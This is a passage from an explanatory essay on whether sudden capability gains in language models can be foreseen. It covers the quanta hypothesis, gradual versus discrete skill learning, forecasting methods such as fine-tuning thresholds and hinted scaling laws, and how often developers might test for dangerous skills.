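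They first tried it on a small model that learned to add three-digit numbers. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions but not the skill of carrying a 1. In the group with the most carries, only 51% of tokens involved carrying. With the new method, the figure rose to 97%. People can define carrying without looking at the curves, so this is good evidence that the method can find real components.

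Kangaslahti and colleagues then applied the method to a 40-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one group with a simple grammatical description. One group consisted of predictions of "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Its loss changed suddenly along one direction, while the ordinary loss on the same tokens stayed smooth.

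This supports Michaud's claim that a smooth curve can hide separate breakthroughs, but it doesn't establish that breakthroughs are typical. In the addition experiment, 36% of the groups had a hidden breakthrough after ordinary loss had levelled off, compared with none when the researchers used ordinary loss curves. But they date a breakthrough to the moment when the change in loss speeds up most, and even a gentle curve has such a moment. The percentage therefore reflects when the groups changed, not how suddenly. The curves also depend on the choice of directions, and Kangaslahti and colleagues consider the best choice an open question. For each direction, they set aside the roughly half of tokens on which it made loss worse, whereas in the quantization model learning a quantum only helps.

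Conversely, a network can change gradually inside while its loss changes suddenly. Barak and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, studied sparse parity, the kind of problem from which Michaud and colleagues built their artificial task. Networks made no visible progress for a long time and then learned the answer abruptly. Barak and colleagues showed mathematically that training had been strengthening the correct solution all along, without visibly affecting loss or errors, rather than searching at random until it found the right digits. In the simplified networks of Nam and colleagues, two parameters similarly grow slowly before a skill improves rapidly.

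So even in the quantization model's best example, "learned or not learned" describes the network's answers better than its internal mechanism. This is a problem for a literal reading of quanta as indivisible modules. It matters less for the explanation of scaling laws, which requires only that a trained model's loss on each subtask be close to all or nothing.

### Could models learn quanta gradually?

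Another possibility is that language modelling divides into separate skills, but models learn each one gradually. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (Brill, 2024) develops such a theory using percolation theory, the mathematics of how randomly connected points form clusters. Two neighbouring points in the data are connected if the same function can handle both. At a critical density of connections, cluster sizes follow a power law, and Brill identifies the clusters with quanta. This offers a reason why the frequencies of quanta follow a power law, which Michaud and colleagues had to assume.

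In Brill's model, a network improves at a cluster as it devotes more capacity to it. The loss that remains on the cluster, as a fraction of its starting value, is

remaining loss = n^(−c/D)

where n is the number of units of capacity devoted to the cluster, c reflects how flexible the network is, and D is the dimension of the cluster. Each extra unit goes wherever it reduces total loss most. At first that is the largest cluster, but soon the network does better by dividing its capacity among several.

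For high-dimensional data and a common type of network, Brill gets α = 1 and c/D = 1. The best division of capacity then gives each cluster an amount inversely proportional to its rank. A network with about 520 units would give 100 to the largest cluster, 10 to the tenth and 1 to the hundredth. The remaining loss on the tenth cluster would be 10%. Doubling the network's capacity would reduce that to 5.6%, and the network would also start learning some 80 new clusters. Many skills therefore improve in parallel, each gradually after a flat stretch.

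That is roughly the pattern that Du and colleagues found on MMLU. A single quantum would predict a step, and the metric explanation predicts steady progress under a continuous score, so neither accounts for the pattern as naturally. But the resemblance is only suggestive. Brill tested the theory on simulated clusters, using a simple method that predicts from the nearest known example, not on language models. The theory also predicts a data exponent of 0.5, well above the 0.37 from the refit of the Chinchilla results. Brill takes the difference as a sign that language models could still learn more efficiently from data.

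The original quantization model is a limiting case of this theory. If c/D is much larger than α, a little capacity is enough to learn a cluster well, and loss depends mainly on how many clusters the network has learned. If c/D is much smaller than α, loss depends mainly on gradual improvement at a few large clusters. Separate skills and gradual learning are therefore compatible, and researchers can't tell from a power law in average loss which kind of learning produced it.

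### The weak quanta hypothesis

In 2026, Michaud took the position that models learn only some of the subtasks of language modelling in discrete steps, which he calls the weak quanta hypothesis. This fits the evidence better than the original assumption that models learn all subtasks that way, because it allows for both the Pythia tokens that improved gradually and those whose jumps survived the seed check. It is also compatible with Schaeffer and colleagues' view that some jumps may be real and others effects of scoring.

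The weaker claim also explains less. If models learn many subtasks gradually, those subtasks contribute to average loss too, so the sum over learned and unlearned quanta no longer accounts for the whole scaling law. The weaker claim is harder to refute as well, because a gradual curve on one task is not evidence against discrete learning on another. To draw definite conclusions from it about a particular skill, researchers would need to identify the discrete subtasks before seeing how models of different sizes perform on them.

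## Can sudden capability gains be anticipated?

Forecasters can anticipate some sudden gains if they already have a test for the skill and can detect some trace of it in smaller models. Under those conditions, the best recent method predicted a larger model's maths score from models trained with a thousandth of the computation. Without such a test, neither account of emergence gives forecasters much warning.

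### What should forecasters measure?

If the metric explanation is right, small models already show signs of a coming ability, but coarse tests miss them. A forecaster should use a continuous score, such as the probability of the right answer, and enough test questions to catch rare successes. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts on average needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* describes PassUntil, a 2024 method that measures such low success rates in small models and uses them to predict the performance of larger ones.

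OpenAI made a similar forecast for GPT-4. According to *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025), the company fitted a power law to smaller models' results on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and extrapolated it to GPT-4, which used a thousand times as much computation. It averaged the logarithm of the pass rate, which gives a rise from 0.1% to 1% the same weight as one from 10% to 100%. The average followed the trend, but results on individual problems sometimes got worse as models grew.

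Under the quantization model, estimating how often the training text uses a skill could help predict when a network will learn it. A network needs a certain number of examples to learn a skill, so a skill used one-tenth as often requires ten times as much data.

A model needs more parameters to learn a quantum that is further down the list of quanta ranked by frequency of use. Frequency falls with rank k as k^−(α+1), so a quantum used a tenth as often is 10^(1/(α+1)) times as far down. For α = 0.083, the exponent Michaud and colleagues measured on the Pythia models, that is 8.4 times as far. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, the model must be 8.4 times as large to learn the rarer one.

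Training computation is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by data. If the developer has no slack in either, a skill ten times rarer therefore needs 84 times the computation. The result depends on α:

| α | Where the value comes from | Data | Parameters | Computation, if both must grow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.083 | Pythia models | 10 times | 8.4 times | 84 times |
| 0.34 | Chinchilla study | 10 times | 5.6 times | 56 times |
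| 1 | Worked examples above | 10 times | 3.2 times | 32 times |

The spacing of a task's quanta determines how much warning a developer gets. If the quanta are 98th to 102nd in the order of learning, a model needs only 4% more parameters to learn the last than to learn the first, so almost any increase in size will take it from none to all five. If they are spread between 10th and 1,000th, learning the last takes 100 times as many parameters as learning the first, and a developer who trains several models in that range will see early stages that give some warning of the later ones.

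### Where frequency forecasts fail

The biggest obstacle to anticipating sudden gains is that nobody can list the quanta that models have not yet learned. Michaud and colleagues' clustering method starts from tokens that a trained model already predicts well, so it can't find skills the model lacks. A forecaster would have to guess which passages of text require a skill that models have not yet learned, and count those.

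Even with a complete list of skills, frequency alone would not give the order in which they are learned, because some skills depend on others. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, added such dependencies to the sparse parity task. Their networks had to learn four simple subtasks, each the parity of four digits, and a composite subtask, the parity of all 16 digits together. When all five subtasks were equally common in the training data, 27 of 40 networks learned the composite one within 2 billion examples. When the data contained only the composite subtask, none of 40 did. A forecast based on frequency would have favoured the second group, since it trained only on examples of the composite subtask. Michaud and colleagues caution that the task is fairly contrived and that the effect may be weaker on real tasks.

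Minniti and colleagues include this effect in a formula:

learning time ∝ difficulty / use frequency

Here difficulty means how hard the skill is to learn given what the network already knows. A network can therefore learn a common skill late if its mechanism is hard to build, or a rare skill early if it needs only a small addition to existing skills. Frequency can also change the order in which networks learn skills. In one experiment, a "child" task used the result of a "parent" task. When examples of the two were about equally common, networks learned the parent first. When child examples were five times as common, most networks learned the child first, apparently by computing its answer directly.

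The training algorithm also affects when skills appear. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a network on two independent parity tasks, one ten times as common as the other. The rarer task took only about twice as long to learn, rather than the ten times its frequency would suggest. They attribute this to Adam, a widely used algorithm that rescales each parameter's updates. In their simplified model, the common skill dominates the updates until the network has learned it, and the rare one then progresses quickly. Plain gradient descent, which doesn't rescale updates, roughly gave the expected tenfold delay. A forecast based on frequency alone would therefore predict the rare skill too late under Adam, which is worse for safety than predicting it too early.

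The evidence from real language models is more encouraging. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained their attention on 91 simple tasks, recording when models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters first passed a fixed accuracy on each one during training. The order was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.81, even between models trained on different text. Copying came first, and multistep arithmetic came late. Some tasks combined two simpler ones, such as turning "run" into "running" and then putting it in capitals. In 54 of 76 cases, models learned the combined task no earlier than its parts.

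Earlier models can therefore give a rough idea of the order in which a new model will learn known skills, but the other 22 cases are too many for dependencies to serve as strict rules. The researchers also predicted the learning curves of held-out combined tasks by comparing a model's internal activity on different tasks, explaining 68% to 84% of the variation on average, depending on the model. They used only prompts that the model had answered correctly, so the method needs a model that can already do the task and can't be used for a skill that no model has.

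Finally, developers now train models with reinforcement learning as well as on ordinary text. The model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. How often a skill is needed then depends on which tasks developers choose. A skill needed for one in ten million predictions on web text may be needed in one of every ten tasks, and a forecast based on the web text would then put its arrival far too late.

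### Why average loss gives little warning

In the worked example with α = 1, learning the 101st quantum reduces average loss by 0.00006 bits. The best formula that Xu and colleagues fitted to their training runs had a typical error of 0.008, more than a hundred times as large. Nobody could tell from the average loss that a model had learned such a skill, even an important one.

Average loss can also hide a large number of missing skills. Suppose that a model never learns every M-th quantum on the list, perhaps because its design is bad at some kind of skill. The quantum in place M × j is M^−(α+1) times as common as the one in place j. Added up over the whole list, the missing quanta therefore account for a share M^−(α+1) of all predictions. If the model has learned everything else up to place n, its loss is

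average loss ≈ a + (b − a) × [M^−(α+1) + (1 − 1/M) × c × n^−α]

where c is a constant that depends only on α. The loss still falls with exponent α, but towards a higher floor. With M = 10 and α = 1, the floor rises by only 0.01 bits, although the model lacks a tenth of the skills that it would otherwise have. With α = 0.083, it rises by about 8% of the difference between a and b.

Researchers estimate the loss floor and the exponent from the same data, so the scaling curve gives them no reason to suspect that a model is missing a group of skills. If a later change in design or training let the model learn those skills, many could appear together. With α = 1, average loss would fall by at most 0.01 bits.

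### How far ahead have predictions reached?

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo's 2023 advice to use continuous metrics was insufficient for multiple-choice tests, as Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues showed in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). They studied five model families on twelve benchmarks and measured, for each question, how closely a model's score followed its training computation.

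"Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?" compares how closely different measures of performance track computation. On a science exam called ARC Challenge, the probability that a model gave to the right answer, out of everything it could have written, had a correlation with computation above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. Rescaling the probabilities so that the listed options added up to one reduced that share to 40%. Switching to the Brier score made little difference, and switching to accuracy weakened the correlations further.

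The cause was how models spread probability over the wrong options. A model that gives the right one of four options a probability of 0.4 will answer correctly if the other 0.6 is spread evenly, but not if a single wrong option gets all of it. The researchers found that the probabilities of right and wrong options tended to rise together as models scaled. But for any given probability of the right option, the probabilities of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude. They suggest forecasting the probability of each wrong option on each question separately, and leave open whether anyone can do this accurately.

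Michaud explains similar data from Wei and colleagues by proposing that models learn the answer format before they learn which option is right. His explanation also fits these results. If he is right, extrapolating from how small models treat the wrong options would fail, because those models would not yet have the skill to tell right options from wrong ones. Whether better curve-fitting can solve the problem therefore depends on which of the two explanations is correct.

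Another approach is to make the skill appear earlier. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) gave small models extra training on the task itself (fine-tuning). Models that had scored at chance then began to improve at a higher loss, meaning at an earlier stage, and more examples moved this point earlier still. The researchers fitted a curve relating the number of examples to this loss, then extended it back to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt to estimate the loss at which a model would begin to improve without fine-tuning.

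They fitted the curve to saved copies of a 3-billion-parameter model and checked it against models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. On all four tests, the predicted loss was within 0.1 of the true threshold. They then left out the later copies to see how early the method would have worked. On MMLU, it succeeded with 4.3 times less computation than the first model past the threshold. The reduction was 3.9 times on GSM8K (a set of school maths problems), 2.3 times on a grammar test and 1.9 times on a test of common sense.

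An error of 0.1 in loss can mean a large error in model size. The team also made a forecast for LLaMA 2, a family of models that almost completely failed a hard programming test called APPS. They put the threshold 0.15 below the loss of the largest version, which has 70 billion parameters, and estimated that a model would need about 325 billion parameters to reach it. By the same conversion, an error of 0.1 would change the required size by more than a factor of two. Nobody could check the forecast because Meta had not trained a larger LLaMA 2.

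Snell and colleagues acknowledge that their method can look ahead only to models trained with about four times as much compute, far short of OpenAI's thousandfold forecast for GPT-4. But OpenAI was predicting further improvement on a task at which smaller models already had some success, which is much easier than predicting when success will begin.

The best recent result nearly closes this gap. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) made tests easier by giving models part of the solution. One method reveals the beginning of a worked solution, and another shows all of it with some words hidden. A third lets a stronger model that has seen the solution influence each word of the answer. Without hints, models in the Delphi family got almost nothing right on GSM8K until their training computation reached about 10^22 operations. Models trained with about a thousandth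 of that computation scored above 7% when they could see half the words of the solution.

Accuracy rose smoothly with both the amount of help and the amount of computation, so the researchers fitted a single formula to both:

accuracy = S(β₁ × log(computation) + β₂ × hint level + β₃)

S is an S-shaped curve with a flat section at the bottom, and the β values are fitted constants. Because the terms for hint level and computation are added together, raising the hint level by a given amount has the same effect as multiplying computation by a fixed factor. The forecast for a larger model comes from setting the hint level to zero and entering that model's computation.

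The third method, fitted to models trained with at most 10^20 operations, predicted the score of a model trained with 10^23 to within 3 percentage points of the true 25.9%. An ordinary scaling law fitted to the same models gave a prediction 13 points too low. Across several model families and three tests (GSM8K, a maths competition and a very hard general exam), the third method had a median error of 4.3 points, compared with 21 for ordinary scaling laws.

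This is strong evidence that models with a score of zero can still contain useful information about larger ones, but it is consistent with both accounts. Partial solutions might reveal a weak form of the whole skill, as the metric explanation would suggest, or they might substitute for quanta that the small model lacks. The forecasts were also easier than real ones because the larger models already existed. The main results exclude cases in which every model in a family scored zero, so they provide little evidence about false alarms. The method also requires correct solutions, which may be hard to supply for a task that no model can yet do.

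### How often should developers test for dangerous skills?

Snell and colleagues point out that policymakers need time to prepare for abilities such as deception or writing malicious software. How much warning they get depends partly on how far developers scale up their models between tests.

A smooth fall in average loss doesn't justify long gaps between evaluations, since a model could gain a dangerous skill with no visible change in the loss. A steady trend on a test of the skill itself is better evidence, but only once models have begun to succeed. Before that, scores at chance show that models lack the skill, but not how close they are to gaining it.

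A model's failure on a task is more informative after fine-tuning. If the model still fails after training on the task, the threshold is probably some distance off. In the tests by Snell and colleagues, however, the shortest lead among successful predictions was 1.9 times the computation. On that evidence, a failure after fine-tuning supports roughly doubling the computation before testing again, but a tenfold increase would be risky.

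Hinted tests might eventually justify longer gaps between evaluations, but the evidence so far comes from maths problems and exam questions. Many dangerous tasks require a long series of actions and a combination of skills. The hinting team expects the method to help with such tasks too. Until someone has shown this, a thousandfold forecast on GSM8K is a poor reason to delay a test for cyberattack skills.

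Developers should also retest a model after substantial reinforcement learning or other post-training, even if the underlying model is the same. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites studies in which post-training brought out latent abilities, so that models trained with similar amounts of computation performed very differently. It therefore estimates the upper range of what models achieve with a given amount of computation. This range is more useful for safety planning than an average, because the most capable model usually matters most.

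When testers can divide a dangerous task into parts, they should measure each part separately. A model that has mastered four of five necessary steps may score zero on the whole task, just like a model that has mastered none, but it is much closer to succeeding.
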